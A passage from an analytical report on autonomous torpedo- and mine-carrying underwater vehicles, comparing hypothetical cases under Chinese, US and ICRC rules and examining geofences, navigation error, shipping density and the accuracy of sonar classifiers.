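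Another problem with Case 5 is that a weapon could change category during its patrol. Software that learns at sea usually has nobody to correct it. One common method, self-training, treats the software's most confident guesses as right answers and learns from them. If the vehicle detects a trawler with a worn gearbox and confidently labels it a submarine, the trawler's noise becomes an example of how submarines sound, and similar trawlers become more likely to match. After enough such mistakes, the vehicle might attack almost anything with a propeller. A legal review before launch would have found only four of the five characteristics, and nobody ashore would know that the weapon now had all five and fell under the ban.

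Even the evolution cell is uncertain, because the criterion requires learning that exceeds human expectations. A manufacturer could say it expected the software to adapt to new sounds as it did. A state could describe case 5 as having three characteristics or four, depending on what its engineers say they expected.

### How late an order to suspend may arrive

Case 2 has a way to stop the vehicle, so its status depends on whether a delay of up to six hours still counts as "at any time".

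Taken literally, "at any time" would exclude case 1 too. In the earlier example of the passing submarine, the torpedo arrives at least eight minutes after the vehicle receives approval, and an officer who changes his mind in that time cannot stop the attack. Submarine crews accept the same limit whenever they fire a homing torpedo without a wire. China has such torpedoes and is unlikely to have meant to rule them out, so the phrase must allow for some delay.

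But China gives no figure, so the phrase can cover much longer intervals. If six hours is acceptable, a government can ask why 24 hours or a week is not. The vehicle in case 3 is in effect the vehicle in case 2 with a listening interval of 30 days, and paragraph 13 does not distinguish between them.

A more useful test would be whether the order can arrive in time to prevent the harm. The pre-authorized vehicle in the earlier example needed seven minutes from detection to hit. If it listens for orders once every six hours, the chance that a listening time falls within those seven minutes is about 2 percent, and the vehicle might well skip it in the middle of an attack. The abort order in case 2 can therefore end a patrol after a ceasefire, with an average delay of three hours, but it can almost never stop an attack that has begun.

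Paragraph 13 requires that people be able to suspend the weapon system, not each attack. Under that wording, being able to end the patrol may be enough. But the paragraph also requires compliance with precaution, which includes the duty to cancel an attack. Case 2 plausibly meets the first requirement, but the argument that it meets the second is weak. A shorter interval strengthens the argument that Case 2 is acceptable, though every climb towards the surface makes the vehicle easier to find.

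### Whether the mine is merely automatic

Case 4 is the most relevant to China's known weapons, because the AJX002 is a minelayer. China could easily classify the vehicle itself as outside the kill chain, since it only steers to a position and releases mines, which then identify and attack submarines.

The table treats the mine as autonomous, but its owner could call it automatic because it follows a rule fixed before laying and does not move, plan or learn. The rule is to release the torpedo when the sound matches a stored pattern. If the mine counts as automatic, the demand that people can suspend it at any time no longer applies. It could then lie armed for months with no way to stop it, limited only by existing law.

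But the vehicle in case 3 also follows fixed rules. Its software is frozen at launch, and it fires when a sound matches. Unlike the mine, which waits and has one torpedo to release, it moves and has to choose between contacts. Still, the mine also has to distinguish a submarine from a freighter, and its torpedo searches for the target by itself. A government that wanted more freedom for case 3 could describe the vehicle as a mobile mine.

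The label is less useful under the GGE's description, which depends on what a weapon can do. A mine that can identify, select and attack a submarine by itself fits the description, whatever its owner calls it. The chair recorded that the group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Navies that rely on mines, including China's, have reason to ask for such an exclusion in the next round.

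### Weapons against equipment with people inside

China also wants to distinguish "anti-equipment" weapons from "anti-personnel" ones. The target in all five cases is a submarine, and an American attack submarine has a crew of more than 130, few of whom would likely survive a torpedo hit in deep water. The paper does not say whether a weapon that destroys a submarine counts as anti-equipment.

A weapon could be classed as anti-equipment or anti-personnel by what triggers it or by whom the attack is expected to kill. By the first test, every weapon in the five cases would be anti-equipment, because the sonar responds to propellers and machinery, not to people. By the second, a torpedo for use against crewed submarines is anti-personnel, and only attacks on uncrewed vessels or empty installations would be anti-equipment. A vehicle may be unable to apply the second test, because some uncrewed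 designs are now as large as a small crewed submarine and passive sonar may not reveal whether anyone is aboard.

Either way, the weapon remains lethal, because China's definition of lethality depends on the charge, not the target. The GGE has moved in the same direction. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a September 2025 draft that defined "lethal" as the capacity to kill a person and added that a weapon used to destroy objects could still qualify. China therefore could not use the term "anti-equipment" to exclude its torpedo-carrying vehicles from the discussion, but it could use it to ask for lighter rules under its "tiered and categorized regulation".

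The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. It would allow attacks on objects that are military "by nature", and gives warships as an example. The distinction rests mainly on whether a target may be protected at the moment of attack, rather than on how many people die. A soldier may be wounded or surrendering, which a sensor can easily miss, and a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. A warship is much less likely to have become a protected civilian object by the time the weapon strikes.

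That reasoning suits submarines better than most targets because civilians own very few of them, but it does not account for neutral navies. A neutral country's submarine is a warship by nature but an unlawful target, and it may sound much like an enemy submarine.

### The case for China's scheme

The best argument for leaving cases 2, 3 and 4 outside a ban is that minefields and patrolling vehicles are among the few ways a weaker navy can keep submarines away. A country with a small navy might expect a stronger one to destroy its radio stations on the first day of a war. If the law required continuous contact with every armed vehicle, the attacker could make the defender's vehicles illegal by destroying those stations. This is a fair example of the harm to legitimate defence that China fears from a general ban.

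The argument works well for case 2, where the defender has built in a way to stop the vehicle and loses that ability only because of what the enemy does. It also works for case 4, if one accepts that navies may go on using sophisticated mines as they have for decades. It is weaker for case 3, because defence doesn't require omitting the receiver. A designer might omit it so that the vehicle can stay deep, or so that the enemy cannot send it a false order to stop. Staying deep is an advantage, since the vehicle in case 2 has to rise 120 times, but it helps attack as much as defence. An authentication code greatly reduces the risk of false orders. The argument gives almost no support to case 5, because the defender could train the software ashore.

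The orders in these cases also do not specify where the area is. The same vehicle could guard its own country's coast or wait outside another country's naval base. China distinguishes between offensive and defensive weapons but does not define the difference, so the distinction does not determine which kind the vehicle would be.

The other argument is that other states might accept a narrow ban. The Review Conference of November 2026 gives this some support, because broader proposals failed there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They obtained only the two-year mandate.

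Russia's opposition to any new ban was a bigger obstacle than the width of the ban. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that Russia led the opposition and that China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. In September the Russian delegate had told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing arguments for any additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia may therefore object to a narrow ban too. A narrow ban might win over states that accept a treaty in principle but want to protect their own programmes, but nobody has tested this by putting China's text to a vote.

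Such a state would give up very little by signing the ban. It could go on building all five weapons described here, including the one that nobody can stop and that keeps changing how it identifies submarines. Defenders of the scheme can reply that its other half, regulation, would deal with these weapons. That is a good reply for case 2, where a regulator could set a maximum interval, and for case 3 paragraph 13 already contains a suitable rule. But China leaves the measures to each country, so the government that built the vehicle would also decide whether the rule applied to that vehicle.

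### The same cases under American and Red Cross rules

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Besides autonomous weapons, defined earlier, the directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that allows a person to intervene and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The wording may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

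The vehicle in case 1 is semi-autonomous, and the directive requires that such a weapon not choose new targets if it loses contact. In case 2 the vehicle probably does not count as operator-supervised, because an abort order that may take six hours to arrive cannot stop an attack that lasts seven minutes. Cases 2, 3 and 5 are therefore autonomous weapons without adequate supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before the forces receive it, and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Commanders may exercise that judgment before launch, so the directive does not prohibit case 3.

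According to the primer, case 5 would also need new testing whenever the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Since nobody can test a vehicle during a patrol, continuous learning at sea would be very hard to approve. The directive offers no protection in case 4 because it excludes mines.

The ICRC relies on limits to the weapon's targets and effects. It would restrict targets to military objectives by nature, and its August 2026 paper defends a draft rule against using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". The ICRC considers predictability and reliability essential to that rule. In case 1 a person approves the particular attack, so the weapon is not autonomous in the ICRC's sense. In cases 2, 3 and 4 the kind of target is permitted, so whether the weapon is acceptable depends on how well the commander can foresee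 which vessels will enter the area over several weeks. Software that changes its own target criteria would be the hardest to defend.

| Case | China's 2022 paper | US directive | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: asks first | Probably acceptable | Allowed without senior approval | Outside the rules for autonomous weapons |
| 2: listens for an abort | Acceptable if six hours satisfies "at any time" | Needs senior approval | Permitted target; effects must be foreseeable and limited |
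| 3: no receiver | Neither category | Needs senior approval | As in case 2, but harder to justify |
| 4: the mine | Neither category, or outside the scheme as automatic | Exempt | As in case 3 |
| 5: keeps learning | Neither category | Needs senior approval and new tests | Probably prohibited as unpredictable |

None of the three clearly allows or prohibits case 3. Under the American directive, the decision depends on a few officials, who may never make their reasons public, and their review can be waived in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. The ICRC's answer depends on the facts of the patrol. China's paper is unusual because the vehicle clearly fails one of its conditions, that it can be suspended at any time, but the paper attaches no consequence to that failure.

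The GGE's December 2025 draft shows one way to remove the gap. It called on states to ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" contain a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralizes them. Because of the "and/or", the vehicle in case 3 could qualify without a receiver by disarming itself after 30 days. The draft was stricter about case 5. It called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, and the vehicle's definition of "submarine" is arguably its most important parameter.

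## Geofences and time limits

Three of the hypothetical vehicles had orders to attack any submarine in a set area for 30 days. A commander who gives such orders relies on a geofence and a time limit. The geofence is a boundary stored in the vehicle's software. The vehicle repeatedly compares its estimated position with this boundary and must turn back or hold its fire if it is on the wrong side.

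### Three boundaries and a clock

A travel limit sets where the vehicle may go, and an attack limit sets where it may fire. The attack limit usually encloses less water, because a vehicle often has to cross areas where an attack would be unlawful. Under the San Remo Manual of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, for example, a warship of a country at war may pass submerged through a neutral country's strait but may not attack from there. It is unsettled whether the same rule covers an armed UUV. If it does, the strait belongs inside the travel limit and outside the attack limit.

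The third boundary limits where the torpedo may run. A homing torpedo chases its target, so a vehicle one kilometre inside the line could fire a torpedo with a ten-kilometre range and sink a ship nine kilometres outside it. A designer can program a boundary into the torpedo, cap the length of its run, or let the vehicle fire only when it is at least the torpedo's full range inside the line.

Travel limits are the easiest to break by accident, because a vehicle whose propeller fails drifts with the current regardless of its software. A limit on attacks is more reliable because holding fire needs no power, so a careful designer would make the weapons safe as soon as the vehicle leaves the permitted area.

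A time limit ends the permission to attack at a set moment, even if the vehicle is still in the right place. It is much easier to enforce under water than a boundary. A quartz clock with an error of one part in a million is 2.6 seconds wrong after 30 days, so the limit needs hardly any margin beyond the few minutes that a torpedo already in the water may run. A time limit also restricts how outdated the commander's information can be when the vehicle attacks. If the permission lapses two days after launch, that information can be at most two days older than it was at launch.

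A timer in a minelayer such as the AJX002 does little good because the mines stay in place after the vehicle leaves, so each mine needs its own timer.

### Finding a position without satellites

A geofence is only as accurate as the vehicle's estimate of where it is. Without satellite signals, a submerged vehicle estimates its position by adding its movements to its last known position, a method called dead reckoning.

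The basic instrument is an inertial navigation unit, which contains gyroscopes to measure turning and accelerometers to measure changes of speed. Software adds up the accelerations to get a speed, then adds up the speeds to get a distance, so small measurement errors accumulate. A gyroscope error of a tenth of a degree in heading puts the vehicle 1.7 metres to one side for every kilometre it travels, or 1.7 kilometres after 1,000 kilometres.

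Most designers add a Doppler velocity log (DVL), which bounces beams of sound off the seabed and calculates the vehicle's speed over the ground from the change in the echoes' pitch. The log measures speed relative to the vehicle's own axes, so the software needs the right heading to turn that speed into movement on a chart. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University addressed this weakness in *A DVL Aided Loosely Coupled Inertial Navigation Strategy for AUVs*. Their software allows for errors in the vehicle's estimated orientation when it converts the speed, and adjusts the weight it gives each reading. In field tests, this cut the typical position error by 78.3 percent compared with a basic combination of the log and inertial navigation. The paper also lists concealment among the log's advantages, although the log emits sound.

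The log works only when the seabed is within range. The British research vehicle ALR6000 could use its log reliably up to about 180 metres above the bottom. Above that height, a vehicle can measure its speed through the water but not the movement of the water. An unnoticed current of 0.2 metres a second carries it 17 kilometres off course in a day.

Sea-floor maps can correct errors in dead reckoning. The vehicle measures the water depth beneath it as it moves and looks for a track on the map with the same sequence of depths. Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues, in *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Range AUVs in Dynamic Under-Mapped Environments*, tested the method on data that ALR6000 had recorded near Antarctica during dives of up to about 200 kilometres. To imitate a vehicle far above the seabed, they replaced its measured speed over the ground with an estimate from the propeller. Dead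 reckoning was then off by 40 kilometres, while map matching kept the error to a few hundred metres. However, they ran the method after the voyages, using a map with a point every 50 metres. The global sea-floor map they describe has a point roughly every 920 metres at the equator, and most of its points are interpolated. Matching also works poorly over a flat bottom, where one track looks much like another.

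The vehicle can also rise and take a satellite fix, which removes the accumulated error but exposes a mast. In a war, the enemy may jam satellite signals or broadcast false ones. A false fix shifts the whole geofence by the same distance. Software can reject a fix 30 kilometres from the dead-reckoned position as implausible, but it might well accept a false shift of two kilometres.

A vehicle can use seabed beacons to fix its position without surfacing. Boeing's *Echo Voyager* (2017), a product sheet for an American XLUUV, claims an accuracy of 2.3 metres with them. Someone has to place and survey the beacons first, which is easier off one's own coast. According to Horowitz, China plans a network of seabed observatories. These could in principle carry beacons, though he does not describe that use.

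### The margin after a long transit

Navigators quote drift as a percentage of distance travelled. Salavasidis and colleagues give a typical range of 0.1 to 2 percent for survey vehicles that run straight and measure their speed over the ground. A high-grade inertial unit can do better than 0.05 percent if the seabed stays in range throughout, but such units are expensive and bulky and use a lot of power. ALR6000, with basic instruments, was 1.2 kilometres out after about 195 kilometres, or just over 0.6 percent. Most of that error built up during the descent and ascent, when the bottom was out of range. Boeing claims 0.15 percent for Echo Voyager without outside help.

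Suppose a vehicle travels 1,000 kilometres to its patrol area without a fix. At 0.15 percent, its typical (root-mean-square) error on arrival is 1.5 kilometres. That is an average sort of figure, and about a third of voyages would end with a larger error. If errors scatter evenly in all directions and follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the true position is more than r kilometres from the estimate is

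P = exp(−r² / E²)

where E is the typical error. For P to be one in a thousand, r has to be about 2.6 times E, or 3.9 kilometres here.

If the navy wants no torpedo to strike outside a square with sides of 100 kilometres, and the torpedo has a range of 10 kilometres, the vehicle must be at least 13.9 kilometres inside the boundary when it fires. That leaves a square with sides of about 72 kilometres, or 52 percent of the original area. The table repeats the calculation for the other drift rates, treating each as a typical error.

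| Navigation | Drift | Error after 1,000 km | Margin for a 1-in-1,000 risk | Share of the square from which the vehicle may fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best inertial unit, seabed always in range | 0.05% | 0.5 km | 1.3 km | 60% |
| Echo Voyager, maker's claim | 0.15% | 1.5 km | 3.9 km | 52% |
| ALR6000, measured at sea | 0.62% | 6.2 km | 16 km | 23% |
| Poor end of the survey range | 2% | 20 km | 53 km | None |

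If the vehicle has good navigation instruments, the distance its torpedo runs reduces the safe firing area more than navigation error does. A 100-kilometre square contains no safe firing position for a vehicle with poor instruments.

The error grows during the patrol, though more slowly than the percentages suggest, because part of it cancels when the vehicle turns round and retraces its course. A position fix on arrival reduces the error far more. Echo Voyager can go about 280 kilometres between recharges, and if it takes a fix each time it comes up to run its generator, the margin never exceeds 1.1 kilometres. A vehicle that stays down longer to avoid detection needs a larger margin. On its card for a 40-metre design, the Chinese shipbuilder claims a range of 3,000 nautical miles under water without a break. At Boeing's drift rate, the vessel would need a margin of 22 kilometres by the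 end.

Any position error when a mine is laid is permanent. If a minelayer is 1.5 kilometres off course, its mines end up 1.5 kilometres from the position its navy records, and whoever clears them after the war starts in the wrong place.

These calculations assume that the software works and that somebody entered the right coordinates. If so, a geofence with a proper margin guarantees a limit on where a torpedo can strike. A fisherman 50 kilometres outside the line is safe from this vehicle however badly it recognises targets, but the safety of a boat inside the line depends on what the vehicle can recognise.

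### The Taiwan Strait

The strait is well suited to accurate navigation because most of it is less than 100 metres deep, so a velocity log can keep the seabed in range throughout. It is also one of the busiest stretches of water in the world. *Ship crossings through global maritime passages* (2024), a bulletin from Britain's Office for National Statistics, estimates that about 1,200 ships a week crossed it in 2023, of which 60 percent carried cargo.

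A geofence covering the strait's full width and 100 kilometres of its length would contain part of every one of those voyages, or about 5,100 crossings over 30 days. At 25 kilometres an hour, each ship would spend four hours inside, so an average of 29 trading ships would be in the area at any moment. The statistics cover only vessels that carry cargo or passengers commercially, so they leave out fishing boats.

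Warships are rare by comparison. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026), from a Chinese think tank that tracks foreign forces, counts three American transits of the strait in 2025, down from 12 in 2021. Other navies also pass through, including Vietnam's in 2025, according to a Taiwanese official cited in Baird Maritime's *Taiwan says China sometimes stages mock attacks on foreign navy ships*. Vietnam has close ties to Beijing, but a geofence does not distinguish its frigates from American ones.

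War would reduce civilian traffic, perhaps drastically, so the peacetime ratio of merchant ships to warships overstates the danger. But China would have strong reasons to keep some of that traffic moving. CSIS's *Troubled Straits* finds that 58 percent of China's seaborne imports by value came through the strait in 2024, and that much of the traffic consists of Chinese ships sailing between Chinese ports. It also mentions a risky option in which Beijing closes the strait to others but keeps it open to Chinese and friendly ships. In that case, most vessels inside a Chinese geofence would be Chinese.

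A six-hour permission limited to a box 10 kilometres wide would cover far fewer ships. The box spans about a fourteenth of the strait's width, so about three ships would pass through it in that time if traffic were spread evenly, which is only approximately true. An officer with a current traffic plot could know the name of each. This is close to what the ICRC (2022) wants from limits on duration, area and scale, which are partly meant to let people exercise judgement and control over "a specific attack". A 30-day permission covering 5,100 crossings is also limited, but it would hardly let anyone judge a specific attack.

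A small geofence is difficult for a submerged vehicle to use. A torpedo that runs 10 kilometres could leave a 10-kilometre box from any firing position inside it, so the torpedo would need its own boundary and the vehicle would need a recent position fix. A six-hour permission also has to begin when the vehicle is in place, and if the commander is to know the shipping traffic at that time, the permission has to be sent by signal shortly beforehand. The tightest geofences therefore suit vehicles that are in contact shortly before the attack, although those vehicles need them least.

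### The South China Sea

Farther south, the central basin is more than 4,000 metres deep in places, so a vehicle at 100 metres cannot detect the bottom and depends on position fixes, maps or an estimate of the current. Its geofence margin has to be wider there than in the strait.

Published shipping counts cover the entrances to the South China Sea better than its middle. Kpler's *From Hormuz to Malacca*, using the company's own tracking data, gives about 440 commercial vessels a day in the Malacca Strait in early February 2026, many of them travelling to or from the South China Sea. Small craft are harder to count. The Manila Times' *China maritime militia activity in SCS peaked in 2025* (2026) reports a daily average of 241 Chinese militia vessels at the reefs that one American research project monitors by satellite. The militia consists largely of fishing vessels that China uses to assert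 its claims. The figure doesn't include ordinary fishing boats, of which there are certainly many more.

The San Remo Manual exempts small coastal fishing boats from attack as long as they do their normal work and submit to identification and inspection when required. A UUV cannot stop and inspect a boat, so its commander can protect such boats only by preventing the UUV from attacking them at all or by drawing the geofence well away from the fishing grounds.

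CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, cites the think tank SCSPI for about 200 warships from 18 countries outside the region, more than half of them American. SCSPI also counts at least 11 American nuclear-powered attack submarines and one guided-missile submarine that deployed to the Western Pacific in 2025, and at least 14 American submarines of all types in 2024. It works from open sources, including the movements of support ships, so the true numbers may be higher. With a dozen or so submarines a year between the East China Sea and the Java Sea, a 100-kilometre square would probably contain none of them on most days. Vietnam, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore also have submarines, so the next one to enter the square could easily be neutral.

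Drawing a geofence also raises a legal problem. The manual forbids attacks in neutral waters, which include a neutral state's territorial sea, normally 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) wide. In a neutral state's exclusive economic zone, a much wider area where it controls fishing and drilling, a warring state may fight but must have due regard for those rights, and must notify the neutral state if it lays mines there. A planner has to enter these zones into the software as coordinates. According to CSIS, China claims roughly 90 percent of the South China Sea, while five other governments and Taiwan have competing claims to parts of it. A geofence that followed China's claims could allow attacks in waters that the Philippines or Vietnam regards as its own territorial sea.

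The coordinates can also go out of date. If the Philippines joined or left a war over Taiwan, the area where a vehicle could lawfully attack would change at once, but a vehicle out of contact would still have the old coordinates. The time limit then matters more than the boundary, because it limits how long the vehicle can act on outdated coordinates.

### Declaring a zone

A navy can also try to empty the area by announcing that ships enter at their own risk. U.S. Naval War College (2013) uses the term "maritime operational zones" for sea areas where a nation purports to restrict others' navigation. Governments have called them warning areas, security zones and exclusion zones, among other names.

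The legal effect of exclusion zones has changed over time. *Exclusion zones in the law of armed conflict at sea* (2016) describes small defensive zones in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905. From the First World War on, navies set up zones in which they treated any vessel as open to attack, and neutral states often objected. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, a state may declare a zone only as an exceptional measure, and the zone may be no larger and last no longer than military necessity strictly requires. The state must publish the zone's location, extent and duration. The same law applies inside the zone as outside, so a freighter that strays in, or whose crew never heard the announcement, is still a civilian ship.

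The ICRC notes problems with exclusion zones in conflicts including the Falklands War of 1982. Britain declared a zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands, and a British submarine then sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside it. The sinking caused lasting controversy, but an exclusion zone is a warning to others and does not by itself confine the navy that declares it, whereas a geofence confines only the navy that programs it and need not be disclosed to anyone else.

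A geofence and a declared zone work well together. Declaring the zone reduces the number of civilians inside it, which a geofence cannot do. A commander may reasonably be more suspicious of a ship that enters a declared zone, but a programmer could turn that suspicion into a rule that anything inside is hostile, which would restore the practice that the 1994 manual rejected.

Declaring a zone also reveals to the enemy roughly where and when to look for the vehicle. A zone much larger than the real patrol area would hide the vehicle better, but it would conflict with the rule against zones larger than necessary and keep neutral ships out of water where they face no danger.

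Declaring a zone defeats the purpose of an ambush but is much less of a burden for a blockade, which must be public to be lawful and works largely by frightening ships away. If enemy submarines also avoid the zone, the navy gets what it wanted without firing. The Chinese parade commentary mentioned covert emplacement for blockade, which fits a sequence in which vehicles lay mines in secret and the government announces the closure afterwards, though no public source confirms such a plan.

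China already announces danger areas for its exercises. In December 2025 it rehearsed a full air and naval blockade of Taiwan for the first time, according to Breaking Defense's *America is sailing through the Taiwan Strait less. Does it matter?* (2026). Ship Universe, a shipping site, reports that the live-fire window announced for one day was 8:00 to 18:00. Such limits on area and time are fairly easy to respect when people are aiming the guns.

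### Chinese writing on bounded areas

There is very little public evidence on whether Chinese UUVs have geofences. Horowitz's testimony describes ranges, payloads and missions but does not mention any programmed limit on where the vehicles may attack. The closest parallel is the fixed patrol route in the unconfirmed firing test of 2010. Such a route restricts the vehicle's movement until it begins an attack but does not limit where its torpedo may go.

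In civilian research at Zhejiang University, Chinese engineers are improving how accurately a vehicle can locate itself. Any geofence would need accurate navigation, but the same navigation would be just as useful to a vehicle without a geofence.

China's 2022 working paper does not call for limits on area or duration, although a submerged vehicle could meet them more easily than the paper's requirement that people be able to suspend it at any time. The ICRC (2026) wants limits on geographic scope and duration for weapons that a treaty would regulate rather than ban, and considers the draft text from the Geneva talks a robust framework for such a treaty. China could support these limits without giving up its own categories of autonomous weapons. They would do little to restrict its navy's use of a minelayer that goes to a chosen place and leaves, but would be considerably more restrictive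 for a 40-metre vessel that may one day hunt across an ocean.

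## Pre-authorized target classes

Once a vessel is inside a geofence, its safety depends on what the vehicle is ordered to attack and how reliably it recognises those targets. The orders name one or more target classes, which are categories of object the vehicle may attack without further human approval. The software needs each class defined as a list of measurements, even if a planner thinks of it as "enemy submarines".

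Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, calls such a list a target profile. It defines this as a preprogrammed set of conditions for using force, typically based on proxy indicators such as weight, heat or acoustic signature (Article 36, 2019). The ICRC objects that people who use weapons with target profiles cannot determine in advance who or what the weapons will strike.

*UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a submarine as a list of measurements. The paper presents a large set of artificial underwater sounds that researchers at Southeast University in China built for testing software. Its "underwater vehicle" has a propeller with five or seven blades, machinery tones between 10 and 200 hertz, and only a weak rhythm in its noise. This is a test category, not a weapon's target class, but a target class would consist of the same kind of measurements.

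Whether a submarine is a lawful target depends on whose it is, whether it has surrendered and which civilians are nearby. Sound is good evidence that something is a submarine and occasionally a clue to its nationality, but it gives almost no information about surrender or nearby civilians.

### How passive sonar recognises a vessel

Passive sonar emits no sound, so it suits a vehicle that needs to stay hidden. Underwater microphones pick up noise, and software cuts the recording into short slices and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. A plot of these values over time is called a spectrogram.

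A vessel's noise has two main sources. At speed, bubbles form and collapse around the propeller, producing a hiss across a wide band of frequencies. The hiss swells and fades as the blades turn, so its rhythm shows how fast the shaft is turning and how many blades the propeller has. A seven-bladed propeller that turns twice a second gives a beat at 2 hertz and another at 14 hertz. The other source is machinery such as pumps, generators and gears, which hum at steady frequencies that appear as thin lines in the spectrogram.

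These lines are useful clues, but they can mislead. A hum at 60 hertz suggests American electrical equipment rather than Chinese, which normally runs at 50, but many merchant ships also use 60 hertz. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, calls line-based methods brittle because a vessel's motion shifts the frequencies and background noise can hide the lines. For example, the tones from a submarine approaching at 5 metres a second arrive a third of one percent higher.

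Recent systems classify the spectrogram with a neural network trained on thousands of labelled examples. The network scores each new sound against every class, and the vehicle treats the contact as a target if the score for the pre-authorized class passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real targets. Whoever sets it decides how many wrong vessels to risk attacking for each real target, possibly weeks before the vehicle encounters any of them.

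Submarines are hard to classify with this method, and well-built ones give the classifier the least sound to use. A slow submarine's propeller makes few bubbles or none, so the hiss largely disappears, and designers mount the machinery on flexible supports to keep its hum out of the water.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar vessels and in new waters

Published accuracy figures are often high. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system adapted from a model trained on 300,000 hours of human speech. The researchers work at Harbin Engineering University, where the reported firing test of 2010 also originated. Their system was 99.32 percent accurate on DeepShip, a collection of Canadian recordings with four classes (cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs), and 99.09 percent accurate on ShipsEar, a smaller Spanish collection with five classes.

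Such scores depend heavily on how researchers divide the recordings. The Harbin team cut them into five-second clips before splitting the clips into training and test sets, so clips of the same ship could appear in both. Software can do well on such a test by recognizing a particular ship, or even the background noise of a particular day, without learning what tankers in general sound like.

Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *UniqueShip*. They trained the same type of network twice on each of three collections, once with a random split and once with each ship kept entirely on one side of the split.

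| Collection | Classes | Same ships in training and test | Ships new to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 4 | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 5 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip | 5 | 82.6% | 66.5% |

Random guessing would score 20 to 25 percent, so the network did learn something general. Doubling the number of ships in the training data added about 2.5 points. If that trend continued, raising accuracy from 66.5 percent to 95 percent would take more than eight million ships. The gains could grow or shrink as more ships are added, but collecting more of the same recordings is not enough.

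Other researchers have run into the same problem. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, rebuilt a published system that had reported 95.13 percent on DeepShip. Their version scored 99.47 percent on its training data but only 62.13 percent on new recordings. The original paper left out some details, so they could not trace the gap to a single cause. Xie, Ren and Xu (2024), in *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, found that almost no earlier study had disclosed how it divided its data between training and testing, so it is unclear how many of the high published scores would hold up under a stricter test.

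Accuracy also falls in new waters. Huang and colleagues at Harbin trained several networks on the Canadian recordings and tested them on the Spanish passenger ships. Standard networks had scored 92 to 96 percent on the Canadian recordings, but scored between 59 and 68 percent on five-second clips of the Spanish ships. The speech-based system fell to 80 percent on the clips, but it recognised 29 of 30 full-length ship recordings. This suggests that recognition can carry over from one sea to another, and a UUV could usually listen for longer than five seconds.

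However, the test set contained only passenger ships, so the test measured how often the software recognises them but not how often it mistakes something else for one, which matters more for a weapon.

### What the public recordings leave out

Almost all public recordings are of surface ships. UniqueShip takes its labels from the radio system merchant ships use to broadcast their identity and position. A submerged submarine cannot use that system, and warships often switch it off. The naval vessels and underwater vehicles in UA-Bench are synthetic, and Sun and colleagues state that their benchmark does not measure identification of real vessel types.

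The recordings are also easier to classify than what a UUV would hear on a real patrol. Hashemi and colleagues kept only ships within 2 kilometres of the microphone and left out every moment when two ships were that close. A UUV in a shipping lane would often hear several ships at once.

Most of these classifiers also choose from a fixed list of classes. One trained only on the four DeepShip classes would label a submarine as a cargo ship, passenger ship, tanker or tug. A weapon's software needs a reliable way to flag sounds that match none of its classes.

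Recognising an individual vessel would help determine whose submarine it is, but is harder still. Tyagi tested whether software could recognise a ship from an earlier passage, using 40 ships. Its first guess was right 25 percent of the time, and 35 percent when he combined two methods. He concluded that the results were good enough to help an analyst working from a shortlist, but not to identify a ship. *ONCship* (2026), a collection of about 4,500 hours of recordings, reports a higher figure, more than 53 percent, for telling individual ships apart. Tyagi's test was demanding because he removed duplicate recordings of the same passage, which alone took away an apparent advantage of 16 to 21 points.

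Navies have their own secret recordings, including recordings of submarines, so the Chinese navy's software could be much better than anything public. The planned seabed network would include listening arrays, according to Horowitz, and could supply more recordings. But the navy's software could also be worse at recognizing foreign submarines, which are rarely recorded and may run their machinery differently in wartime. The world has only about 500 military submarines, so a navy could in principle record most types, but not collect the thousands of examples that public datasets have for cargo ships. China has not published a target class or an error rate for any of its undersea vehicles.

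### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a vehicle's software is far better than the public systems, recognising 95 percent of enemy submarines and giving a false alarm for only 2 percent of other contacts. Suppose also that one contact in 200 is an enemy submarine.

In every 200 contacts, the one submarine produces 0.95 alarms on average. The other 199 contacts produce 199 × 0.02 = 3.98 alarms. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

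0.95 / (0.95 + 3.98) = 19 percent

In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of contacts that are real targets, the share of true alarms is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

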